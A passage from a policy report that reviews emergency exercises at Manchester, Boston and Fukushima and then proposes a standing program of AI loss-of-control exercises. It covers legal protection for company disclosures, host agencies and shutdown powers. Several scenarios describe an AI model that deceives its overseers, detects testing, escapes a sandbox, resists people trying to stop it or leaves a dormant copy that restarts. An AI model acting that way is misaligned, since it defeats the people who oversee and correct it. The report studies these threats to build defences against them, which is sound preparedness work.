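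Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results by calling them "strong objective evidence". The answers came from volunteers describing their own work several months later. Three of the five researchers had worked in the public health agency's emergency response department when the exercises took place, although they did not help to run them. But a more independent source supports the central point. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), led by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, accepted that the draft plan for distributing patients had worked well, though he was concerned about how long the injured waited to leave the scene.

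### Manchester's police and fire service

The police, ambulance and fire services had also exercised before the attack, the police reportedly more than 100 times in the preceding two years. In May 2016 Exercise Winchester Accord simulated a terrorist attack at the Trafford Centre, a shopping mall. The force duty officer, the police inspector who takes charge in the first minutes, could not keep up with his tasks. The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reports that firefighters arrived 90 minutes late. In July Exercise Sherman simulated an attack in the City Room, the arena foyer where the bomber struck ten months later.

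The response to the real attack went wrong in much the same way. By 26 minutes after the explosion, the duty officer was struggling with his different roles and people could hardly reach him by telephone, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. Firefighters arrived more than two hours after the blast. Only one paramedic was in the City Room for the first 44 minutes, and only three ever treated people there. Rescuers carried the wounded out on advertising hoardings and crowd barriers because nobody had brought stretchers from the ambulances. The Manchester Arena Inquiry concluded that one of the victims, John Atkinson, would probably have survived with a better response.

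British emergency services have a common method for avoiding this, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles, under which commanders meet in one place and assess the danger together. They did not meet on the night. The method had also failed in earlier incidents, and at one point Saunders suggested abandoning it. He concluded that it was sound but needed more practice and "the right sort of practice".

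Exercise Winchester Accord showed that the police duty officer had too many tasks a year before the Manchester Arena bombing, but the police mistook the cause of his overload. They were testing whether he could work from headquarters instead of the control room, so they blamed the location, although he would have been overloaded anywhere. Greater Manchester Police says it now has a rigorous process for testing how it communicates with the other services.

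Exercises appear to have helped the hospitals that night but done little for cooperation at the scene. Timing may explain part of this, since the hospitals had practised two months earlier, while the Trafford Centre exercise was a year old. The hospitals also had an easier job, because they were away from the danger and their staff treat serious injuries every week. But the kind of fault probably mattered most, because a hospital can change how it supplies blood on its own authority, whereas the police, fire and ambulance services could only fix their problem together. Hurricane Pam's workshops had the same pattern of success and failure.

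### Boston

Supporters of exercises most often cite the response to the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. Two bombs near the finish line killed three people and injured more than 260, and everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. The city had held Urban Shield, a large 24-hour exercise, in each of the two previous years, and its hospitals had drilled for mass casualties.

*Why Was Boston Strong?* (2014), a Harvard study by Leonard, Cole and colleagues, credits both this preparation and the large public events the city manages every year for how quickly senior officials from different agencies began working together. The marathon is a kind of annual full-scale exercise, with road closures, a command post and thousands of people who need medical attention, so nobody can separate the effect of Urban Shield from that of the race.

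Luck and geography also helped the wounded. A medical tent stood near the finish line, and Boston has an unusual number of major trauma centres, all close by. The bombs went off on a state holiday, when hospitals had fewer planned operations, and shortly before a change of shift, so two sets of staff were on hand. A city with the same exercises but only one trauma centre would very likely have lost more people.

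Four days later, police officers from many forces rushed, often without orders, to the suburb of Watertown, where the suspects were. Some fired in ways that endangered other officers. The Harvard study found that leaders coordinated well but officers in the street did so much less. Chiefs had met often in exercises, but it is hard to simulate hundreds of officers arriving uninvited.

### Fukushima

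Japan had held a national nuclear emergency drill almost every year since 2000, after a fatal accident at a fuel plant in 1999. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

Japan's nuclear emergency drills had not prepared officials for an accident as large as the one at Fukushima in 2011, or for one that came with an earthquake and tsunami. The Japanese parliament's independent commission (2012) found that the drills had become a formality. In the drills, a computer system used data on the release of radioactive material to forecast where it would go. In the accident, the plant could not supply the data, and officials made little use of the forecasts when ordering evacuations. The local emergency centre, about five kilometres from the reactors, lost power and communications, and staff had to abandon it. When the government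 ordered the first evacuation within three kilometres, only about a fifth of residents of the host town knew there had been an accident.

Training inside the plant also had gaps. A separate government investigation found that none of the operators on duty at the first reactor had ever run its isolation condenser, an emergency cooling system that needs no pumps. They and their managers misjudged whether it was working when cooling was the most urgent task.

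The plant's owner and the regulators had failed to protect the site against a large tsunami, so it would be unfair to blame the drills for the meltdowns. But because the drills repeated a mild accident every year, officials missed chances to discover that the centre and the forecasts depended on electricity. The most useful preparation at the site came from a real event. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007, the company built a building at Fukushima Daiichi that could withstand a severe earthquake. It opened in 2010, and the plant's manager led the response from it.

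### Debriefs

The evidence for debriefs, the discussions held after an exercise, is much stronger than the evidence for exercises as a whole. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 people and found that those who held a debrief did about 25 percent better than those who did not. The effect size, d, was 0.67. This is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed team beat about three-quarters of the others. Keiser and Arthur (2021) pooled 61 studies and found an effect of 0.79, which would put the average debriefed team ahead of nearly four-fifths of the others.

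These large effects come from controlled comparisons and are a good reason to debrief after every exercise. But the evidence is mostly from individuals and small teams, such as flight crews or students on a simulator, who soon repeat a similar task. A crew member who hears that she spoke too late can speak earlier on the next flight. A government's next exercise may be four years away with different participants, and fixing a problem may require money or another department's agreement.

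Members of a small team also mostly know what happened, while a large organisation may not. After the Manchester bombing, the chief constable told an official review that the duty officer had informed the other emergency services that a terrorist attack had been declared. This was untrue, although the chief constable was repeating what he had been told. The Manchester Arena Inquiry found it alarming that he was mistaken on so crucial an issue.

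### How often, and how varied

Skryabina and colleagues conclude that the optimal frequency for emergency exercises is unknown. England's health service requires hospitals to hold a communications exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year, and a live exercise and a command post exercise every three years. Staff in Manchester stressed that they had practised recently. One said that after a moment of panic she found her action card and "fell into training mode", but she doubted whether she would have done as well six months after the exercise.

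Research on skills in general suggests she was right to doubt it. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 53 articles on what happens when trained people stop practising. Performance fell by about 0.1 standard deviations within a day, and by 1.4 after more than a year without practice. At that point the average person performs worse than about nine in ten people who have just finished training. Mental tasks faded faster than physical ones, which is a concern for incident commanders, whose work is mostly judgment.

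A national exercise every two years is too rare to keep individual skills fresh. It can still test plans and introduce people to one another, but skills such as declaring an emergency need short drills in between, like those nuclear plants hold.

Staff turnover makes long intervals between exercises worse. If FEMA kept losing about 17 percent of its staff a year, and exercise players left at the same rate, fewer than half of the players in one National Level Exercise would still be there four years later. Written procedures remain when people leave, which is one reason the action card in Manchester was so useful.

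Frequent practice need not be expensive. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, found that simple simulations produce many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises at much lower cost. The Socrates exercise used the Emergo system, in which staff move symbols for patients through a model of the hospital. Of the 28 survey respondents who took part in Socrates, 24 said it made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who attended Elsa, the tabletop exercise. This suggests practising in real time is more useful, though several people attended both exercises.

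There is less evidence on whether varying the exercises helps. Experiments on learning generally find that varied practice makes people perform worse during training but better when the task changes. Fukushima fits this, since years of similar drills left officials helpless in an unfamiliar accident. But a scenario that closely matches the disaster doesn't guarantee a good response. Exercise Sherman used the same room that the bomber later attacked, and the emergency services still failed there.

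### False confidence

Exercises may also do harm by persuading officials that they are ready. An organisation that passes an undemanding test every year can use the result to reassure ministers, insurers and itself, and has less reason to look for weaknesses. The Manchester survey could support this view, since staff who had taken part in exercises felt better trained but did not rate their response any better.

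The worst example comes from the Japanese city of Kamaishi, on the day of the Fukushima accident. Residents of the Unosumai district had used a new disaster prevention centre as the assembly point in tsunami drills because it was closer than the official refuge on higher ground, although it was not a designated tsunami shelter. When the tsunami came, many people went to the centre as they had practised, and more than 160 are thought to have died.

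But in the same district, schoolchildren who had practised running uphill without waiting for instructions left their schools at once. When their assembly point looked unsafe, they went higher. Almost all of the city's nearly 3,000 schoolchildren survived. The two groups fared differently because the adults had rehearsed a convenient version of the evacuation and the children a realistic one.

The Manchester survey has a second piece of evidence against the charge of complacency. After the attack, 86 percent of staff who had taken part in exercises said that people had identified limitations in the emergency plan, compared with 64 percent of other staff. Those who had exercised were also more likely to understand how the limitations would be dealt with. Complacent staff would presumably have noticed fewer faults. The exercises may, however, have attracted staff who were already more critical.

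The police there also had a warning, because Winchester Accord had gone badly, but they found a reason to discount it. It would be better to have someone outside the organisation choose the hard parts of the scenario and interpret any failures, as federal inspectors partly do at American nuclear plants, than to hold fewer exercises.

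## Private firms and confidential information in national exercises

Outside planners can write a hard scenario for a company only if it reveals its weaknesses. An AI developer might have to tell them that its monitoring misses certain network traffic, or that an unreleased model can break into systems that its current one can't. Attackers could exploit the monitoring gap, and rivals would like to know what the new model can do. Regulators might open a case over either disclosure, and anyone suing the company would ask a court for the documents.

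US law protects companies in several ways when they share confidential information with the government, but most of these protections were written with power stations, pipelines and banks in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the main protections as they stood in March, and two have changed since.

### Protecting documents

Under a 2002 law, companies can confidentially report weaknesses and security incidents to DHS through the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program. Officials may not release this information under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Regulators and private litigants may not use it directly in a civil case.

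To qualify for protection, information must concern the security of critical infrastructure and not customarily be public, according to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*. A developer would therefore have to argue that a test of an unreleased model meets that description. The developer must also request protection in an express statement accompanying the written material, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2022). If a player mentions a weakness aloud during an exercise, the company must follow up in writing to have that information protected.

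The program covers only voluntary submissions. If Congress made loss-of-control exercises compulsory and ordered developers to describe their systems, those descriptions might not receive the protection that voluntary ones do. The law also protects only what DHS receives, so a regulator that demanded the same facts from the company's own files could still use them.

FOIA has a separate exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which applies at any federal agency. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company mostly has to show that it keeps the information private. A company can easily show this for a training method, but it would find it harder to argue that an out-of-date telephone list is "commercial". The agency must also release any part of a document that it can separate from the exempt parts. The exemption does not limit what the agency itself does with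 the document.

### Protecting meetings

The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that advise federal agencies to meet in public and keep public records. A group of companies that plans an exercise with officials and then recommends changes could easily fall under the act. In 2006 DHS created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), where companies from each infrastructure sector met with officials. DHS used a power in the Homeland Security Act to exempt the council from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. DHS (2006) quoted its advisers' warning that disclosure would show enemies how to attack infrastructure and how to make failures spread.

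A single DHS decision in March 2025 ended both CIPAC and the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, whose members had included the heads of several AI companies. Industry groups could still meet, but they had no assurance of confidentiality when officials joined. The oil and gas sector stopped giving the government the findings of its cyber working groups, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research institute. This is only one sector, but it is unusually direct evidence that companies share less when they lose legal protection.

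On 1 July 2026 DHS set up a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, for an initial two years. The notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, exempts it from the advisory committee law in nearly the same words as CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022). Meetings are closed, but CISA must post their agendas, according to AFCEA, an association of defence and security professionals. Edwards's *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (2026) describes four types of council, including one for industries that don't fit the existing sectors. Frontier developers could use a council of this type.

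Industries used to choose their own members, but CISA's director now approves them. The government could use this power to bring in a developer that other members would rather leave out, or to remove one that had fallen out of favour.

It is less clear how much protection members have. HIPAA Journal, which covers medical privacy, reports that DHS dropped a liability protection that had let executives discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory risk, but FDD says the new body keeps the old legal protections. The exemption covers meetings but leaves their records subject to FOIA. Companies often miss this, according to a former CISA employee in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*. Until DHS settles the question in writing, a developer's lawyers will probably assume that the liability protection is gone.

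### Sharing warnings

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government or one another. An indicator is a technical sign of an attack, such as the network address an intruder used. After the July break-in, the law could have covered a list of addresses that Hugging Face sent to other companies, but it would not obviously cover an account of why OpenAI's staff had dismissed an earlier alert.

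The law was due to expire in September 2025. It has since lapsed twice, and Congress has renewed it for short periods, most recently to 11 December 2026. The House's annual defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech.

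Short renewals are awkward for exercise planners, who may invite a company a year ahead without knowing whether the protection will still exist when the exercise takes place. These renewals already affect AI. *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that industry associations told House leaders that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses, depends on the law.

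Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices or to hold back products together, and an exchange of business plans can become evidence of such an agreement. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes an exception for sharing threat indicators and for helping with a cyberattack, so developers could rehearse warning one another about an escaped agent. They would have weaker legal protection if they used the exercise to agree on when each of them would withdraw a model from customers, and the presence of officials would not make that agreement legal. Planners could instead ask each developer to write its own shutdown rule in private and show it only to the organiser.

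Security teams also mark documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share them. "Red" means only the people in the meeting, "amber" the recipient's organisation and clients who need to know, "green" the wider security community, and "clear" anyone. The labels are a convention, so someone who ignores one usually won't be breaking a law, though they may stop receiving warnings. A label also does not prevent a document from being used in court.

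These tools would work together unevenly for the fictional developer whose staff notified the government 65 minutes late. Its after-action report might list the network addresses the agents used, a gap in the sandbox, and the two hours the incident lead spent waiting for confirmation. The 2015 law covers the addresses, as long as Congress keeps renewing it. The infrastructure program could cover the gap if the company submits it voluntarily and CISA accepts that the sandbox bears on critical infrastructure. The two-hour wait is the hardest to fit under either law, yet it is what a government would most need to know about. In any case, a court could order the company to produce its own copy of the report.

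### What Cyber Storm publishes

Cyber Storm, CISA's national cyber exercise, has had to handle confidential company information since 2006. The ninth exercise, in April 2024, simulated attacks on cloud services over three days. According to CISA's public report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), more than 200 organisations took part, over 100 of them private.

Much of the protection for firms' information came from the exercise's design. The attackers, a group called the NS9 Snakes, and their software were invented, though the planners based the software on real flaws that became public in 2016. Players stayed at their own workplaces and dealt with an attack on their own organisation, while CISA's controllers ran the exercise from Arlington, Virginia. A food company could therefore test its staff without giving CISA a map of its network. But CISA had to rely largely on what players chose to report.

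CISA released the report that September and marked it "clear". It lists the participants, but its eight main findings do not name any companies. One passage reports that "many customers" were surprised by how little cloud providers can see of a customer's data during an incident, without giving the number of customers or identifying their providers. The report is more direct about the government, whose procedures for coordinating during a major cyber incident "are not well understood". Participants supplied the evidence through questionnaires and debriefs and also proposed the recommendations, which may partly explain this difference.

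The report also repeats a federal board's criticism of cloud companies, made after the board investigated a real break-in. The board named Microsoft and called its security culture inadequate, while CISA's report applies the criticism to "some" providers. Investigators can name a company once the damage is public, but CISA has a reason not to, because it needs companies to volunteer for its next exercise.

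This approach attracts companies. The food industry's information-sharing centre closed in 2008 because too few companies used it, and the industry did not set up another until 2023. In 2024, 30 private food and agriculture organisations joined Cyber Storm.

### What AI developers have to gain and lose

An exercise needs less of a developer's secret information than its lawyers might fear.

| Secret | Who could exploit it | What an exercise needs |
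|---|---|---|
| Unreleased capabilities | Rivals, foreign governments | A rough level, such as whether the model can break into a well-defended network alone |
| Security weaknesses | Attackers, litigants | Where an agent could get out, and who would notice |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Thieves | Where copies are stored, and who can delete them |
| Safeguards | People trying to get around them | Which ones could fail, and how staff would find out |

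No one in an exercise needs the model weights, and planners can describe most capabilities loosely. They have to be more specific about weaknesses, because a scenario that avoids them tests very little.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) lists what companies gain from working with the government: information about threats, analysis of national risks that no single company could do, and a chance to talk to officials outside a regulatory setting. Threat information is probably less useful to a frontier AI developer than to a water company, since the developer understands its own models better than any agency does. But officials may know who is trying to steal its model weights. A company can also benefit from what others disclose without taking part itself. The CRS report cites a 2019 OECD study that found this problem in infrastructure partnerships, along with a fear that companies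 that disclose a weakness will have to pay to fix it.

Regulation seems to encourage companies to cooperate. Oil and gas companies have been more active in partnerships in heavily regulated work, such as offshore drilling, than in less regulated work onshore. A company with no regulator gets little credit for cooperating, and AI developers are still close to unregulated.

A California law passed in 2025 makes openness easier. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer that has already reported an incident has less to lose by replaying it in an exercise.

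In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators with that access could help write a realistic exercise scenario without the company sending documents to anyone. How much they could contribute would depend on the terms of their access. OpenAI, for example, kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's report on the July break-in.

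Investigations and share offerings also discourage openness. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating AI companies. A company under investigation has a reason to write down as little as possible about its failures, but an improvement plan needs a written record of them. A company offering shares must tell investors about serious dangers to its business, so it might have to disclose in its prospectus an exercise in which staff took nine hours to stop an agent. If it left the exercise out, shareholders could sue.

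Companies are probably under more pressure to withhold information in exercises. The California law and the evaluators mostly reveal a company's plans and models, while an exercise produces a record of what staff did wrong, which would interest investigators and shareholders. Even after a real breach, OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia what it knew.

### Four ways to protect companies, and their costs

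Planners can use a fictional company, as RAND did with FlowGPT in Europe and the electric cooperatives did with Uncanny Valley REA. Firms then don't have to reveal confidential information, and officials can still practise deciding when to declare an emergency. But engineers playing a fictional company's staff can't find out whether their own shutdown procedure works. Planners could ask each developer privately for one real weakness and combine these in the scenario, though players might guess which developer each weakness came from. Fictional companies are better suited to a first exercise for officials than to a test of a developer's staff.

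A neutral organiser could collect real details and show each participant only what it needs. The E-ISAC does something similar for utilities. In AI, the organiser would hold a list of weaknesses at every major developer, which would make it a target for spies. It would also need the companies to take part again, so METR's worry about the effect of a harsh report would apply after every exercise.

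Security clearances for company staff mainly let the government share its secrets with the company, rather than protect the company's own. An agency could brief a developer on a foreign group trying to steal its model weights and build the scenario around that threat. But clearances take months and are rarely open to foreign citizens, who make up a large part of the AI workforce. On-call engineers probably wouldn't have them, so the company would send other staff to take part in the exercise. A classified report would also be hard to use, since most of the people who need to fix the faults could not read it.

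The most useful measure would be a law that bars regulators and litigants from using exercise findings against participating companies. Companies could then test their real weak points, so the protection would not make exercises less realistic. CISA could not promise this protection itself because it has no authority over the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general or private lawsuits. The law should cover only the exercise record, so that a regulator that found the same weakness independently could still act.

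The protection would weaken accountability, because a company could admit a known fault in an exercise to make the admission unusable. Congress could limit this by ending the protection when a company misses the deadline in its own improvement plan. The rule would still be unfair to people harmed by an agent that escaped through a gap before the deadline. They could not use the exercise report to show that the company had known about the gap, and would have to prove it from other records.

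## What a standing AI loss-of-control exercise program would need

Legal protection would make companies more candid in an exercise, but someone still has to run the exercises year after year and make sure the right people attend. The table compares how existing programs do this.

| | Who must take part | Who writes the scenario | Who judges | What becomes of the findings | What the public sees |
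|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPOFF, 2000–2007 | Federal departments; states volunteer | The sponsoring office and its contractor | Mostly the participants' own staff | No required corrections until 2007 | Short summaries |
| National Level Exercises | FEMA must hold them but can't compel other agencies | FEMA, within White House priorities | The sponsoring organisation | A federal database, with little sign that agencies use it | The scenario, but no recent results |
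| GridEx | Nobody, though utilities must test their plans somehow | The E-ISAC; each utility adapts it | Utilities judge themselves; NERC judges the whole | Recommendations that NERC can't enforce | A report without ratings |
| Nuclear emergency exercises | The plant's owner; states and counties can refuse | The company, with federal review | The company, then the NRC; FEMA for governments | The company must correct faults; the NRC can order a repeat | Inspection reports and a score for each plant |
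| United Kingdom | Ministers, in the largest exercises | The lead department | The lead department | Action plans promised, but not required by law | Reports that come late or not at all |
| AI exercises so far | Nobody | The organiser | Usually nobody | Mostly recommendations without an owner | Detailed reports from think tanks, almost nothing from companies |

Of the older programs, only the nuclear one requires private companies to carry out exercises in front of an outside evaluator who can order them to repeat the exercise. In the others, the participants or organisers judge the results, and outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone fixed what went wrong.

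The AI exercises and the older programs have nearly opposite strengths. Think tanks with no stake in the players' performance wrote most of the AI scenarios, and the older programs rarely have scenario writers that independent.

### What others have proposed

Some of the main proposals for AI emergencies call for exercises, but each would train different people. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the federal government hold regular drills and revise its plans after each one. It covers three threats: a model that escapes control, a foreign government that steals a model, and users who get round a model's safeguards to make biological weapons. A July 2025 RAND study by Somani and colleagues recommends that developers write rules for when staff should raise the alarm and hold regular training exercises on them.

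In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* by Egan, Michaels and Withers. The report recommends regular joint tabletop exercises led by CISA, with companies and non-profit groups among the players. It also suggests contests in which teams attack and defend AI systems, and adversarial tests of developers modelled on the stress tests that regulators give banks.

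A program would need all three. A developer can drill its engineers every month without learning whether the government's duty officer answers the phone.

An exercise could also test measures from other proposals. According to Egan and colleagues, the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan directs agencies to add AI to CISA's playbooks for cyber incidents and DHS to set up a centre for sharing warnings about AI security. Stix and colleagues want "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans" and limits on what AI systems can reach and do.

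China has included AI in its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that define four severity levels for generative AI incidents and apply the four phases China uses for natural disasters: preparedness, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues put prevention first, comparing it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. American developers have no common severity scale, which players in an exercise need to interpret an inject the same way.

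Gruetzemacher's distinction between accidental and adversarial loss of control is the most useful one for an exercise designer. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely for people to keep up. He would respond with circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people set up in advance and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. In an adversarial loss of control, a system works against the people trying to stop it. He would respond with graduated escalation, in which increasingly senior people authorise increasingly harsh steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the danger is over.

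Engineers can drill a circuit-breaker on a test system because it either trips or doesn't. Escalation is a series of decisions, so it suits a tabletop exercise first and a functional exercise later. Staff may not know at first which kind of incident they face, so a good scenario would make them work it out.

### A duty to take part

Two existing laws would let federal agencies begin without waiting for Congress. The 2006 act that created the National Exercise Program requires FEMA to test the national preparedness goal and "other related plans and strategies", as quoted in the Federal Register. A separate law, 6 U.S.C. § 665h, covers a National Cyber Exercise Program within CISA. It calls for prompt after-action reports and model exercises that companies can adapt. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the program should also, where practicable, simulate the partial or total loss of government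 or infrastructure networks.

Both laws put the duty on an agency, and neither requires frontier developers to take part. The nearest model for such a requirement is the nuclear licence, which has no equivalent in AI. Legislators could instead copy the electricity industry's testing rule, perhaps through a short amendment to California's law, which already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan.

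A law requiring developers to run tests should also require a joint exercise every few years, with cloud companies and model hosts attending, because tests that each developer runs in private would not show whether two companies can work together. Until such a law passes, government contracts could include the same requirement.

The program would also need to require officials to take part. In 2007, DHS proposed a schedule that would have required cabinet officers to join five exercises a year (Aftergood, 2007, *National Exercise Program Would Test Crisis Response*). That summer, some departments still had not named anyone to help plan the last TOPOFF exercise. For AI, the people who most need to attend are less senior. A company should have to send the engineers who are on call that week, because they, not its policy staff, would decide whether to halt a test run at 3 a.m.

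### A host agency

FEMA knows how to run exercises, and the President can call on it for emergencies outside the main disaster law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*. But it has lost about a sixth of its staff, and its work gives it little reason to know how AI models behave. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, has the technical knowledge but is small. CISA is the strongest candidate to run the program, since it already runs Cyber Storm and has held two AI exercises with companies. It would need CAISI to check the scenarios and FEMA to simulate what happens when hospitals lose their computers.

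This arrangement has a weakness: CISA deals with cyberattacks, so its staff may look for an attacker when there isn't one. Britain's system, in which one department leads on each risk, is the nearest model for deciding beforehand who should lead.

The White House may choose a different host. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and the federal government's role (LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026)). The force will review how the government learns of AI incidents and recommend ways to strengthen its response "under existing authorities" (Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing a Wall Street Journal account of the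 charter). It could therefore give CISA the job, but a recommendation to compel developers would probably fall outside its brief.

### Keeping pace with new models

Nuclear plants change slowly enough that an exercise every two years is reasonable. AI models change much faster. Egan and colleagues note that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete programming tasks that take a person about five minutes. GPT-5, released two and a half years later, could complete tasks that take two hours and 17 minutes. That is a 27-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every six months. At that rate, the length of the tasks models can complete would grow about sixteenfold between biennial exercises. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so sixteenfold is probably a low estimate.

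FEMA's planners were already working on their 2024 exercise in January 2023. An AI scenario written that early would describe a model that developers had replaced by the time of the exercise. Planners can set the players, objectives and rules a year ahead but wait until about eight weeks before the exercise to describe the model.

A new model should also prompt an extra exercise. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already sets "trigger points", based on measures such as the computing power used in training, for when developers should test a model again. Reaching one of these points could prompt a drill for the staff who would have to stop the model.

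### Scenarios, and someone to play the agents

Developers could draft their own scenarios for inspectors to review, as nuclear plants do, but those scenarios would rarely include failures the developers had not imagined. Outside evaluators embedded at a developer could add more difficult elements, starting from Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of control structures.

Wasil and colleagues wrote a scenario in which the crisis begins before any model escapes, which most exercises so far would skip. A developer under pressure from competitors uses a new model to automate most of its own research. Tests suggest the model is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably and can tell when someone is testing it. A few employees are worried but don't know whom in government to call, or whether anyone would take them seriously. In an exercise, planners could give one player the test results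 and another the employees' concerns, and see how long it takes for both to reach the same person.

An ordinary list of injects can't represent an opponent that adapts, because the next inject arrives even if players have blocked the route it depends on. In the mock assaults on nuclear plants, trained attackers look for gaps the guards have left. An AI exercise could use a team of people to play the agents, under written rules about what the agents can see and do, with an umpire to settle disputes. Because hundreds of agents can act at once, the umpire should allow that team several moves for each move the responders make.

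People will still play agents imperfectly, because they will tend to choose plans a person would think of, and a real model might not. Using a live model as the opponent would be more realistic, but the Hugging Face intrusion began with live agents in a security test. An exercise that caused a similar intrusion would be hard to defend, so exercises should not use live models until someone can show that the test environment will contain them.

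The script also has to let players win early, which TOPOFF's did not, and let them lose after they seem to have won. Gruetzemacher warns that responders might contain a hostile system, lift the restrictions and find that a dormant copy has started up again. Play should therefore continue after everyone thinks the crisis is over.

### Who can order a shutdown

Nuclear operators have agreed-upon triggers and a time limit for declaring an emergency. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a start on something similar, but it is voluntary and applies only to OpenAI.

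If a developer could not or would not act, the government would look for a power to order a shutdown. Egan and colleagues describe several emergency powers, but none fits well.

| Power | Limit in an AI emergency |
|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | Creates no powers itself; opens the way to more than 130 others |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States |
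| Defense Production Act | The main powers had expired as of 1 November 2025 |
| CISA's emergency directives | Bind civilian federal agencies and firms that run systems for them |

The directives at least show how fast an order can work. In 2024 CISA gave agencies two days to disconnect a remote-access product with a serious flaw. But CISA could not use that power on an American company that had lost control of its own model, and the economic powers act probably would not apply either. One of the 130 other laws might. Government lawyers could find out cheaply through a tabletop exercise, and if they found no law that applied, Congress would know what kind of law to write.

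Such an exercise should include the model's customers. A shutdown would harm hospitals that use the model to schedule staff, and ministers or governors who have never heard hospitals describe that harm might order a shutdown too readily or hesitate too long. Circuit-breakers raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since some will trip by mistake. A drill can measure how long service takes to return, which will affect how cautiously a company is willing to set the cut-off.

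### Judges and corrections

HSEEP lets the host choose its own targets, but AI developers already face some reporting deadlines set by others. California requires a report within 24 hours of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. The EU code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to Zhang and colleagues. One scenario could trigger all these deadlines, and an evaluator would only need to check the time of each report to see which were late.

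Other measures need someone who understands the systems. Wasil and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside AI companies, like the inspectors nuclear regulators post at plants. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do this work if the terms of their access allowed it. For example, they could count how many planted copies of a fictional rogue model the engineers find.

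Egan and colleagues propose a permanent AI Security Review Board that would investigate real incidents and could subpoena companies. They drew the idea from the failings of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a part-time panel that completed three major investigations. That panel could not subpoena telecommunications firms when they grew reluctant to share information about a Chinese intrusion, and the government dismissed its members in early 2025. A permanent board would also have the staff to judge exercises. However, a company will be less open in an exercise with people who might subpoena it later, so investigations and exercises need separate staff, and the exercise record needs the legal protection that company lawyers will ask for.

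Nuclear plants are again the closest precedent for correcting faults, because inspectors recheck old weaknesses at the next exercise. Most faults worth recording will concern people and procedures, so they will still need fixing even if the company has retired the AI model involved. Serious faults should have a deadline that matters to the company, such as the release of its next model. Faults that involve several agencies need someone at the White House to be responsible for them, since the TOPOFF sponsors couldn't order another department to fix anything.

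### Foreign partners and money

Canada, Britain and Australia each took part in at least one TOPOFF exercise. Egan and colleagues mention that Australia, New Zealand, Britain and Canada sent observers to CISA's first AI exercise in June 2024, but the observers presumably made no decisions. The Medicare breach shows that a more active role should include direct contact with American developers. If a developer's duty officer had to telephone a counterpart in Canberra during an exercise, both sides would learn whether the number works.

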